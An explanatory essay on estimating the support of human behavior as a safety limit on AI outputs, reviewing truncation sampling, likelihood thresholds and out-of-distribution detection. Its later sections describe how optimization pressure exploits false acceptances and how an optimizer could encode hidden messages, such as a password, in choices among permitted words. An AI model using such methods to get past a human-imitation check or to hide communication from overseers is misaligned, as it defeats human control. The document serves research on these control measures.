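# Estimating the Support of Human Behavior for Open-Ended Text and Agent Actions

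## What human support means and why a model's probabilities do not show it

In probability theory, the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. Human support is likewise the set of outputs or actions that humans produce with nonzero probability in a given context. It matters for AI safety because one possible way to limit a capable system is to let it do only what a human might have done in its place. Enforcing this limit requires a membership test, which is any rule that accepts an output as human-like or rejects it.

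The fact that a language model gives a string a positive probability does not show that a human would write it, because the model gives every string a positive probability. This is true even before any reward training, when the model is an imitative model, trained to predict what humans write. Such a model should give probability zero to a string that no human would write, but it gives a positive probability to random keystrokes and to a page of computer code that no programmer alive could have written unaided.

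### Support for a word, a text and a course of action

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, define the support for the next token as the set of tokens x with P\*(x | prefix) > 0, where P\* is the true distribution of text and the prefix is everything written so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so a text is in the support exactly when every token in it is. An agent's trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one run. Only the actions count toward human support, because observations, such as a web page failing to load, come from the environment. A trajectory is in human support when a human with the same earlier observations and actions would have a nonzero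 probability of taking each action.

How often people guess a particular word depends heavily on the context before it. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment with 216 sets of sentences. In one set, the target word is "glasses", and one sentence describes a woman with terrible vision who "has to wear glasses in class", while another describes a mother who insists on the glasses. Across all sets, people guessed the target word about 91% of the time after the most helpful opening and about 1% after the least helpful.

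A text has support in a population if at least one member might write all of it. Each line of a long proof might occur to some mathematician even if no single mathematician could write the whole proof. A test that checks each line separately against "humans in general" will wrongly pass that proof.

### Why training leaves no zeros

At each step, a language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The exponential of a finite number is always positive. Therefore, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*, every finite completion that the generation rules permit has a positive probability unless someone masks tokens by hand.

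Softmax is one of several ways to turn a model's scores into probabilities. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats it as the solution of a problem that rewards both high scores and entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. The entropy term becomes infinitely steep as a probability nears zero, so softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Replacing the entropy term with a quadratic one yields sparsemax, which does give low-scoring tokens zero probability. In *Sparse Text Generation*, Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020) trained language models with entmax, a family of functions that includes both, and their models assigned some tokens zero probability. This made the models hard to evaluate with the standard measure, perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a single reference word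 with probability zero makes it infinite for the entire sample. One of the substitute measures they proposed adds a small amount back to every token's probability.

The deeper cause is thus the log loss. In training, the model pays −log p for each word that actually comes next. In natural logarithms it pays 4.6 for a word it had given one chance in a hundred, 13.8 for one chance in a million, and an infinite amount for a word it had ruled out. Insurance against that is cheap: moving 1% of the probability from the plausible words to the rest of the vocabulary costs about 0.01 per token. To do well on new text, Hewitt and colleagues argue, a model must either locate the zeros of the human distribution, which is hard for something as complex as language, or hedge everywhere. (They formalize the hedge by treating the model as the human distribution blended with a nearly uniform one.)

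A small probability can therefore reflect either a hedge or a rare human choice. Larger probabilities also differ from human frequencies. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared the Pythia family of models with human responses to 3,085 unfinished sentences. At least 100 people had continued each sentence by one word. The best-fitting model gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three in four people had supplied. These models are small by current standards, and the fit generally improved with size. Some of the gap may also come from the task, since filling in a blank is not quite the same as writing a web page or book. Still, treating a model's probability as the share of humans who would say something can give an estimate that is off by a factor of three for the most common answers,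 and there is little reason to expect better estimates for rare ones.

### Why a larger corpus does not help

Looking an output up in a large collection of human writing, without using a model, works tolerably for single words but fails for anything longer, because nearly every long human text is new. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) indexed the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens, and searched it for pieces of Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after its cutoff date. The search found that 5% of two-token sequences, 98% of ten-token sequences and, to the nearest percent, 100% of hundred-token sequences were new.

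In text sampled from a Pythia model, 93% of the ten-token sequences did not appear in the corpus. A rule that rejects sequences missing from the corpus would reject human writing somewhat more often than the model's.

Learning theory gives a more general reason for pessimism. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a detector that sees more and more examples from an unknown target set and must eventually decide whether everything a language model generates belongs to that set. They prove that this is exactly as hard as identifying the target set. Identification from positive examples alone fails even for simple families of sets, such as the regular languages, an older result restated in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024). The intuition is that any finite sample fits both a small set that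 contains only those strings and an infinite set that also contains many others.

In this setting, labeled negative examples remove the obstacle for every countable family of candidate sets. Karbasi and colleagues are concerned with factual errors, which an expert can label as false. Negative labels are harder to get for human support, because nobody can observe that no human would ever write a given page. The "negative" examples are therefore either guesses or outputs of a particular machine, used to represent everything a human would not write.

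### Measuring what the sample has missed

A sample can be used to estimate the total probability of the outcomes it does not contain, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate, developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the share of observations whose outcome occurs exactly once in the sample.

Suppose 100 people complete the sentence "He hated bees and feared encountering a ..." and 40 write "hive", 25 "swarm", 15 "bee", 9 "nest" and 5 "wasp", while the other six each write a word that nobody else does. (The counts are invented.) Six of the 100 answers are unique, so the next person has an estimated 6% chance of writing a word not yet on the list. This works because the share of unique answers is how often an answer does not appear among the other 99, which estimates how often a new person's answer would be missing from a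 sample of that size.

The estimate has limits that matter for membership tests. It gives the total probability of unseen outcomes but doesn't identify them, so the 6% may belong to one word or to a thousand. For whole pages, almost every observation is unique, so the estimate is close to 100% and the next page is almost certainly new, which agrees with Merrill and colleagues' counts. The theory also mostly assumes independent draws, so it is safer to count people or documents than neighboring words. *Just Wing It* (2024) notes that dependent sequences have received much less study, although language modeling inspired some of the early papers.

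Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same count to models. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong right after pretraining. No pattern separates a true birthday the model has not seen from a false one. The same may be true along much of the edge of human support, where nothing in the data would distinguish unseen human outputs from unseen inhuman ones.

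### From exact support to effective support

Good doubted that one can usually estimate the number of unseen species, and *Optimal Support Size Testing* (Wang, 2026) takes that doubt as its starting point for an easier problem. *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms* (2024) explains that estimation is difficult because arbitrarily many outcomes can share an arbitrarily small amount of probability. No sample of practical size will reveal them, yet each counts fully toward the support. In a two-outcome example from Grendár's *Effective Support Size*, the distributions (0.5, 0.5) and (0.999, 0.001) both have a support of size two, though the second almost always yields the same outcome.

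Statisticians therefore leave out a small share of the probability. The ε-effective support size is the smallest number of outcomes that together cover all but ε of the probability. With ε = 0.01, Grendár's second distribution has an effective support size of one. Wang proves that a number of samples proportional to n / (ε log n) is enough to produce an estimate that, with probability at least two thirds, is no higher than the true support size and no lower than the effective support size or n, whichever is smaller. So a sample can establish a minimum for the number of different things people do, but not a maximum.

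A membership test judges one output at a time, so it is easier to define effective support by a minimum probability for each output than by a limit on the total probability left out. Effective support is then the set of outputs that humans produce with at least some stated small probability in a given context. This makes the claim testable, but ruling out rare behavior takes many observations. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails a problem in all of 8,192 independent attempts, its chance of success is below about 3.7 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. For n attempts without a success, the bound is roughly 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that humans do something less than once in a million occasions would therefore require observing about three million occasions without seeing it.

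A floor also requires deciding what counts as one output. If each of the 500 tokens on a page had a one in ten chance, the exact page would have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, and a floor of one in a million would exclude every page anyone has written. The floor can instead apply to single steps, which has the weakness shown by the long proof, or to groups of outputs. Wu and colleagues use groups, adding up the probabilities of all correct answers to a question and checking whether the sum exceeds ε. For humans, the equivalent would be the probability that a person produces any text making a given argument, or any plan with a given effect. Someone must then decide which outputs belong in the same group, and that choice can determine whether an output counts as within human support.

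### Two errors with unequal costs

A false acceptance means accepting an output that no human would produce in that context. A false rejection means rejecting an output that some human would produce. Under effective support, an output counts as human only if humans would produce it with at least the stated probability.

No test can eliminate both the error of rejecting human behavior and the error of accepting behavior outside the support. For exact support, only a test that accepts everything is sure never to reject human behavior, because a word's true probability may be arbitrarily close to zero. Hewitt and colleagues observe that nobody can therefore guarantee that an allowed set smaller than the full vocabulary contains the whole support.

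When the aim is pleasant prose, false rejections and false acceptances do about equal harm, since the result is only a dull sentence or an odd one. For a safety limit, false acceptances are worse. After a false rejection, the system can draw another output or hand the case to a person, losing some time and perhaps a good unusual idea. A false acceptance lets it carry out the kind of action the limit was meant to stop, and some of those actions can't be undone. This is a reason to make the test strict, but a test that is too strict will reject inventive outputs, most of which are rare, and operators who see it block ordinary work every hour will be tempted to loosen it or switch it off.

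### What search does to a small error rate

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, as the expected log-ratio of their probabilities over samples from the first: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]. Its value depends on the order of the distributions. If humans choose each of two actions with probability 0.5 and never take a third, and a model gives the three actions probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the divergence is about 0.02 from humans to model but infinite from model to humans. Language model training minimizes the divergence from humans to model, so it only slightly penalizes putting a little probability on things no human does.

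Best-of-N, the simplest form of search, draws N outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score, which may come from a checker or a second model. The model itself does not change. But if a kind of output has probability s in a single draw, it appears at least once among N draws with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and best-of-N keeps it if it scores highest.

Reward training changes the model itself, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. It often includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model. For a fixed starting distribution q and a score R, Wu and colleagues show that the best solution multiplies each q(x) by exp(βR(x)) and rescales, where a larger β means a weaker penalty. For example, if some outputs score 1, all others score 0, and the outputs that score 1 start with a total probability of one in a thousand, they end with 96% at β = 10. The model's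 behavior changes almost completely even though its exact support stays the same.

Real training runs show a milder version. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) examined the positions where training had shifted the next-token probabilities most and found that 89% to 99% of the trained models' top choices were already among the original model's top three. In answers to competition mathematics problems, however, one type of reward made an initially unlikely first token dominant. The original models had given that token an average probability of only 1.9% in one case and 0.4% in another.

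Selection and training of this sort exert optimization pressure, meaning that they favor outputs with a high score, including high-scoring outputs that a membership test wrongly accepts. If a test wrongly accepts one random output in 10,000, a developer who checks 1,000 random outputs has a 90% chance of finding no errors. A search over 6,900 outputs has even odds of containing at least one false acceptance, and a search over a million will contain about 100. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap between evaluations with hundreds or thousands of queries and deployments with billions.

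Whether one of the 100 errors wins depends on the score. If the score is unrelated to how human-like an output is, the winner is about as unlikely to be an error as any other accepted output. But people usually search because they want something better than ordinary human work. If the inhuman outputs score highest, the winner is almost always one of the 100. The error rate is then near 100% on the outputs the system uses, even though it is 0.01% on random outputs.

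Four questions follow for any method of estimating human support, whether it judges single words or the actions of an agent in a browser:

1. What is its reference set, meaning the examples that calibrate it? Whose behavior do they record, and in what context?
2. What does acceptance mean? A high model probability, a close match to known human text and a classifier's verdict are different facts about an output, and none of them is membership itself.
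3. How often does the method err on ordinary outputs, in each direction?
4. What does an optimizer find when it searches among the outputs that the method accepts?

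## Next-word cutoffs as estimates of what a human could write next

Truncation sampling generates text by removing the least likely tokens at each step, rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and drawing the next token from those that remain, called the allowed set. Developers adopted it because text drawn from a model's full distribution can drift into nonsense. Hewitt and colleagues also interpreted the allowed set as an estimate of the true support for the next token, which makes a cutoff a test of whether a single word belongs to that support.

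### The smoothing mixture

Hewitt and colleagues represent a model's hedging with the blend P_model = λP\* + (1 − λ)Q, where P\* is the human distribution, Q is the near-uniform smoothing distribution, and λ is at least some constant near 1, such as 0.8. A word outside the support of P\* gets all of its probability from Q. If Q gives no word more than (1 + δ)/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary and δ is a small constant, then such a word has a probability of at most 0.2(1 + δ)/V. For the language model GPT-2, with 50,257 tokens, and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.0000044. Any word with a higher probability must get part of it from P\*, which means a human could write that word. This is the basis for the absolute probability principle, that a cutoff should not remove a word with a high probability.

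Under the relative probability principle, a cutoff should remove only words that are also improbable compared with the rest of their distribution. The principle follows from a second assumption, that smoothing is weaker where the human distribution has high entropy h. Under this assumption, the model gives a word outside the support a probability of at most α·exp(−h), where α is a constant and exp(−h) is the probability of each word in a uniform distribution with the same entropy. Hewitt and colleagues say this is probably their most tenuous assumption, but they defend it by arguing that a context like "The" has high entropy because the model was trained on many continuations of it.

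### Four cutoffs and the word after "Donald"

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Epsilon-sampling keeps every token with probability above a fixed threshold ε. Eta-sampling, which Hewitt and colleagues propose, keeps every token with probability above η = min(ε, √ε·exp(−h)), where h is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, used because the human entropy is unknown.

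GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document begins with "Donald". That word alone exceeds the 0.95 total for top-p at 0.95, so top-p removes every other next word. In general, top-p can remove a word with a probability of almost 1 − p. Here that is about 5%, more than ten thousand times the limit of 0.0000044.

With eta-sampling, by contrast, take ε = 0.0009, so that √ε = 0.03, and suppose the other 4% after "Donald" is spread evenly over 40 words, at 0.1% each. The entropy is then about 0.32, so the second term, √ε × exp(−entropy), is 0.03 × 0.73 = 0.022. The threshold is the smaller term, ε = 0.0009, so all 40 words are kept.

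Now suppose that an opening such as "My name is" can be followed by 2,000 equally likely words. Each has a probability of 0.0005, so epsilon-sampling at 0.0009 would remove all of them. In eta-sampling, the second term is 0.03 × 0.0005 = 0.000015. This is smaller than 0.0009, so it becomes the cutoff, and eta-sampling keeps every word. The second term sets the cutoff whenever the model is more uncertain than it would be among 33 equally likely words.

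If the smoothing mixture were exactly right and its constants known, a threshold of this form would admit no word from outside the support and would reject as few human words as possible. In practice, Hewitt and colleagues searched for the ε that maximized MAUVE, an automatic score of how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones. For epsilon-sampling, the best values lay between 0.0003 and 0.0009, which is 70 to 200 times the limit computed above. Either the model's errors are much larger than the mixture allows or the tuning excluded rare human words to get cleaner prose, and probably both are true. The reference set is web text, since GPT-2 learned its probabilities from web pages and the tuning used more of them.

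Human judges also compared eta-sampling with top-p. They saw the first 35 tokens of a web document and the last 70 tokens of two long continuations, and chose the ending that more plausibly came from the same document. They preferred eta-sampling to top-p by 53 to 39 in a first study, and by 159 to 118 with 17 ties in a second (p = 0.0138). However, the real ending beat top-p by only 56 to 43, so the judges had some trouble telling GPT-2's endings from human ones. These results are fair evidence that eta-sampling gives more coherent long documents than top-p, but weak evidence about support, because a judge can find an ending plausible even if no human would have written it.

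### When a threshold is provably safe

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) replaces the mixture with a condition on the model's errors. Suppose the model gives every token at least exp(−δ) times its human probability. (This δ is not the δ in the mixture.) The model can overestimate one token's probability only by underestimating others, each by at most a share 1 − exp(−δ) of its human probability. The model therefore overestimates no token's probability by more than 1 − exp(−δ). A token that no human would write has a human probability of zero, so any threshold of at least 1 − exp(−δ) removes it.

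The condition is demanding, because a threshold of 0.0009 is safe by this argument only if the model underestimates no token's probability by more than 0.09%. If the model gives even one token half its true probability, the threshold has to be at least 0.5. The only upper bound on δ that the paper proves for all models is the negative logarithm of the smallest probability the model assigns. For GPT-2 that probability is at most 1/50,257, so the matching threshold is above 0.9999.

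A threshold also cannot keep a good word while removing a worse word that the model ranks higher. Finlayson and colleagues trace some of these ranking errors to the softmax matrix W, which holds one row of numbers for every token. The model multiplies W by its hidden state, a list of about 700 to 1,600 numbers in the GPT-2 family, to get 50,257 scores. With so few numbers in the hidden state, the model cannot produce most distributions over tokens, and raising one token's score tends to raise the scores of tokens with similar rows. After "Taylor", GPT-2 gives 43% to "Swift" and 0.22% to the fragment "Sw", whose score is probably raised by its similarity to "Swift".

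Their alternative, basis-aware sampling, uses this structure. If training has found the best hidden state for a context, the human distribution p\* and the model's distribution p̂ satisfy Wᵀp\* = Wᵀp̂, so the probability-weighted average of the rows of W is the same under both. For each candidate token, the method looks for a distribution that satisfies this equation, gives the candidate zero probability and raises no other token's probability by more than a factor of exp(δ). If no such distribution exists, humans must sometimes use the token, so the method accepts it.

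Their toy example has three tokens with one-number rows 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, model probabilities 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, and a permitted factor of 1.9. The distribution (0, 0.70, 0.30) has the same average row as the model's, up to rounding, and stays within the factor, so the first token might be one that no human uses. No distribution that meets both conditions gives zero to the second or third token. The method therefore rejects the first token, at 33%, and keeps the third, at 17%. A plain threshold with the same δ would be 0.47 and keep only the second token.

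On real text, basis-aware sampling rejected "Sw" after "Taylor" and accepted the less probable "Hanson". It also rejected "Lee" and "Martin", even though both are valid surnames. After "Donald", it kept "J" (1.4%) and "Glover" (0.6%). Eta-sampling kept only "Trump", but at a much stricter setting than the one worked out above.

The full calculation took over a minute for a single token. An approximation with 20 constraints took about a second, and the average was roughly a tenth of a second per token because high-probability tokens need no check. The approximation can reject more tokens than the full calculation but never accepts extra ones. Human judges slightly preferred the results to ordinary eta-sampling, by 43% to 38% with the rest tied at one setting and by 48% to 47% at a stricter one. The study was a pilot, and one version of the method accepted no tokens for some openings.

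### Checking the assumptions

The arguments in both papers depend on the model's probabilities staying close to human frequencies, but the best-fitting model in Jacobs and Grobol's comparison gave only about 25% to words that 75% of people supplied. Under the smoothing mixture with λ of at least 0.8, such words should get at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, so λ would have to be one third or lower. That would put Finlayson and colleagues' provably safe threshold at 0.67, which almost no words in ordinary prose would pass. Even if the fill-in-the-blank task exaggerates the gap, the model's true proportional shortfall would have to be several hundred times smaller to justify a threshold near 0.001.

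The true probabilities of human sentences are unknown, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) built an artificial language in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*. They trained one GPT-2 model on web sentences and treated its output as the language, which gave them the exact probability of every sentence. New models trained on a million of these sentences gave too little probability to sentences from the language, especially the rarest ones, and too much to scrambled sentences. More training data reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it.

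This supports the general picture of probability leaking from human text to nonsense. It counts against a single small δ, because the errors are largest among rare outputs, which are the ones a membership test has to decide on. The errors are also not close to uniform. If "Sw" after "Taylor" is a mistake, its 0.22% probability is about 110 times what a uniform distribution over the vocabulary would give it. Basis-aware sampling handles that kind of error better, but its equation holds only where the hidden state is the best possible one for the context. Training may not meet this condition, because it adjusts one set of weights for all contexts together.

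### How many human words the cutoffs reject

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured false rejection directly in *The Truncation Blind Spot*. They ran five open models over 5,261 human texts (fiction, Wikipedia articles and news) and counted how often the word a person had written fell outside the allowed set.

| Cutoff | Setting | Human tokens rejected | Average size of allowed set |
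|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | k = 10 | 18.8% | 10 |
| Top-k | k = 50 | 8.1% | 50 |
| Top-p | p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 86 |
| Top-p | p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 211 |
| Epsilon | ε = 0.0003 | 4.2% | 91 |
| Epsilon | ε = 0.0009 | 6.7% | 44 |
| Eta | ε = 0.0009 | 5.3% | 89 |

Epsilon- and eta-sampling do better than top-p for the size of set they allow, as Hewitt and colleagues' argument predicts. But even the best setting in the table rejects about one human token in 24. The rejections fall mainly on content words. In a separate analysis with smaller GPT-2 models, top-k at 50 rejected 24.4% of content-word tokens, compared with 2.7% for function words such as "the" and "of". A test with this pattern is therefore more likely to reject the words that say what an unusual human idea is about than the grammatical words around them.

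False acceptances are harder to count. Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2024), in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, recorded every word that follows a given sentence opening in English Wikipedia and measured how far each cutoff overshoots the smallest allowed set that contains all those words. With the methods tuned to the same average overshoot, top-p usually covered less of the needed set than plain top-k. Eta-sampling needed very different settings for different models, so a threshold calibrated on one model can't simply be reused on another. At the lowest level of overshoot, for example, ε was 0.092 for Llama-2-70B and 0.673 for Llama-3-8B.

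The Wikipedia-based measure is good for comparing cutoffs, but it doesn't give a false acceptance rate. It ignores wrong words that rank above the last word seen in Wikipedia, and it counts reasonable words as errors if Wikipedia doesn't contain them.

### Newer cutoffs

The best-known recent rule, min-p, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. It adapts well to flat distributions, but at the common setting of 0.05 it fails on the "Donald" example in the same way as top-p. The threshold is 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.048, and the alternatives have a combined probability of 0.04, so min-p removes them all.

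The original evidence for min-p was also weaker than it first looked. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found that the paper introducing min-p had left out a third of its human ratings. With those ratings restored and a correction for multiple tests, min-p was significantly better in only one of 12 comparisons. It also did not beat other samplers on grade-school mathematics problems when each sampler was tested with the same number of settings.

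Much of the work on cutoffs concerns temperature, a parameter that flattens the next-word distribution when it is high. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, found that six of thirteen open models lost 17 to 38 points on a multiple-choice benchmark when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. Applying a cutoff recovered most of the loss. On models that kept their accuracy, no cutoff improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0.

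A more basic problem for estimating support is that changing the temperature before applying top-p or min-p changes the set of allowed tokens, even though what humans would write stays the same. Top-k allows the same tokens at any temperature, as do two newer rules. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose raw scores lie within n standard deviations of the highest, and the rule in *Min-k Sampling* (2026) cuts where the scores drop most steeply. *p-less Sampling* (2025) computes its cutoff from the whole distribution and has no parameter to tune.

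*Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) points out that nearly every cutoff in use sorts the vocabulary by probability and keeps the top part, so of any two allowed sets, one contains the other. (Typical decoding, which favors words of average surprise, is an exception.) A new cutoff changes how many words are kept but can't fix errors in their ranking. Garcés Arias and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the human side, finding that probability alone can't separate a rare word that fits from a rare word that doesn't.

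Khanbayov and Kurban also show why benchmark scores are weak evidence about support. They ran min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.95 with shared random draws, so that the two produced the same text for as long as possible. The texts still diverged in about 94% of generations of 1,024 tokens. Yet accuracies barely differed across the eight pairs of samplers for which they measured both divergence and accuracy.

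### Why acceptable words do not add up to an acceptable text

Suppose that each accepted token has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, given that everything before it was right. The probability that a 100-token text has no errors is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the probability of at least one error is about 39%. For a 500-token page, the probability of at least one error is about 92%. Keeping errors to 1% of pages would require an error rate of about one token in 50,000.

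One wrong word also makes another more likely. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four, blended with a uniform distribution. Once the model draws a word that never followed those four in its training text, it has no counts for the new context, and its output becomes incoherent.

False rejections accumulate in the same way. If a cutoff rejects 4.2% of human tokens and the rejections are independent, only 1.4% of 100-token human passages contain no rejected tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that rejections can depend on one another, and if they cluster in certain passages, more passages will have none. Top-p at 0.99 rejects only 0.8% of human tokens, but by the same calculation it would still reject at least one token in more than half of the passages. A developer could allow a few rejected tokens per page, but that rule applies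 to the whole text and needs its own calibration.

Even a perfect record on single words would not show that a cutoff works for whole texts. In principle, the exact support of whole texts can be built up one word at a time, but this requires knowing what people would write after each exact opening. If nobody would write an opening, no human distribution exists for the next word, but the model still computes a distribution and the cutoff still accepts words from it.

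Effective support, which sets a minimum probability, also fails to compose. Writers occasionally choose a token with a probability of 0.001, but no one chooses 100 of them in a row, and a text made of 100 such tokens would pass epsilon-sampling with a cutoff of 0.0009 at every step. By comparison, a reference model gave the human text in Garcés Arias and colleagues' data an average log-probability of −2.73 per token, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 15.

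Truncation also changes how probable whole texts are relative to one another. After each cut, the sampler scales up the probabilities of the surviving tokens, by more when the cut removed more probability. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) shows that the product of these scaling factors differs from text to text, so the resulting distribution is not simply the model's distribution with some texts removed.

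### What a search can reach inside the allowed set

A next-word cutoff permits an enormous number of whole texts. If only one step in four offers ten permitted words and every other step offers one, a text of 100 words has 10²⁵ permitted versions. Random sampling mostly produces the probable ones, but a search for high reward can settle on improbable ones because the cutoff treats all permitted words alike.

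If a cutoff allows 100 tokens and five of them are wrong, with a probability of 0.1% each, a random draw picks a wrong token 0.5% of the time. But a search can pick one at every step if the wrong tokens raise the reward. The search may need to do this only at the start, because the cutoff depends on the text so far, and once that text follows a strange pattern, the cutoff can exclude the tokens a person would use to break it. When Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-2 a prompt that repeated "The feeling!" over and over, top-p allowed only the token that continued the loop.

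An optimizer can produce text beyond human ability using only tokens that the cutoff permits. Suppose a prompt asks for the prime factors of a 600-digit number. A model that cannot factor the number will assign about equal probability to all ten options for each digit of the answer, so any of the usual cutoffs will permit most or all of them, and the correct answer will be among the permitted texts. A person guessing digits would essentially never write that answer, and no one could work it out by hand, but an optimizer rewarded for correct factors can output it if it has enough computing power to find them. An optimizer can also hide messages in its choices among permitted words. Fifty choices between two ordinary words can encode 50 bits, enough for a short password.

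Cutoffs exclude some text, such as random keystrokes in the middle of a sentence, and stricter settings leave a search fewer texts to choose from. The strictest setting, top-k with k = 1, permits exactly one text per prompt, but in Garcés Arias and colleagues' data it also excludes about half of the tokens that people wrote.

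## Likelihood thresholds on whole texts

A test that scores a whole text can reject a long run of rare words that a next-word cutoff would accept one at a time. In the simplest such test, a developer uses an imitative model to compute the log-likelihood of each text in a reference set of human texts, picks a cutoff that most of them exceed, and accepts any new output that also exceeds it.

A cutoff at the 5th percentile of the reference set rejects about 5% of new human texts of the same kind. Acceptance means only that an output is at least as predictable to the model as the least predictable human texts above the cutoff. The calibration uses no inhuman texts, so it can't show how often the test accepts them.

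### Total and average scores

The score can be the text's total log-likelihood or its average log-likelihood per token. Setting a minimum on the average is equivalent to setting a maximum on perplexity.

A text's total log-likelihood falls with every added token. At −2.73 per token, the human average in Garcés Arias and colleagues' data, a 500-token page has a total of −1,365. A cutoff at that value would also accept a 100-token text whose typical token had a probability of one in 850,000. Averaging over tokens removes this effect of length, but it also makes single errors harder to detect. If one token on the 500-token page had a probability of one in a million, the page's perplexity would rise only from 15.3 to 15.7.

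The two scores can also rank the same texts in opposite orders. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-2 large to score text from Wikipedia articles that editors had rated good or featured. Three of its examples are below, with approximate log-likelihoods calculated from the reported lengths and perplexities.

| Text | Length | Perplexity | Average log-likelihood | Total log-likelihood |
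|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity." | 10 | 187.9 | −5.2 | −52 |
| A sentence about Nero's rulings and the lower class | 17 | 77.3 | −4.3 | −74 |
| A list of ten video game titles | 38 | 10.4 | −2.3 | −89 |

The sentence about Nero's popularity has the best total and the worst average. The list has the best average because each title resembles the one before it, although few readers would call it the most human of the three. Context also affects a sentence's score. Scored together, the two Nero sentences have a perplexity of 60.6, which implies a perplexity of roughly 40 for the sentence about popularity when it follows the other.

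Most of the sentences under 25 tokens in this collection had perplexities between 100 and 1,000. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 12.38 with the same model for human continuations of web pages, in passages of up to 200 tokens. A developer who calibrated on such passages and set a limit of 50 would reject most short encyclopedia sentences. Separate cutoffs for each length and genre would help, but someone would have to decide the genre of each unfamiliar output.

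Formatting also affects the score. A missing full stop has almost no bearing on whether a person wrote a sentence, but removing the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity in Wang and colleagues' data from 169 to 280. Removing all punctuation raised it to 690. A few extreme sentences inflate these averages, so the exact sizes of the increases mean little.

### Foreign data that scores better than familiar data

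Engineers have long proposed the same test for catching unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers. They train a generative model on the classifier's training images, then refuse to classify any image to which the model gives a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, which computes an image's exact likelihood. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then used it to score SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

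The results are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of color values in the image, so lower means more likely. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the house numbers' log-likelihood was about 3,300 bits higher on average. Outliers do not explain this result, because the whole distribution of scores had shifted. A cutoff loose enough to keep most of the photographs would also accept nearly all the house numbers.

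The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits (2.958 against 1.833), with models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet, and with two other kinds of model. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. It was not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not give the CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood. For one restricted class of models, Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the gap to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's log-density. A later explanation uses typical sets, which the next section covers.

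Text models show a weaker version of the problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a summarization model on BBC articles, gave it documents from other sources, and recorded the perplexity of the summaries it wrote. They measured how well the score separated these documents from BBC articles using AUROC, the probability that a random document from another source gets a worse score than a random BBC article. A value of 0.5 means the score does no better than chance.

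| Source of the documents | AUROC of perplexity |
|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.424 |
| 38 other news publishers | 0.665 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 |
| Informal Reddit stories | 0.909 |

Perplexity separated Reddit stories from BBC news fairly well, but it scored the CNN and Daily Mail documents as more familiar than the BBC ones 58% of the time. A common failure suggests how this can happen. For some CNN articles, the model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that is useless as a summary but may well be easy to predict.

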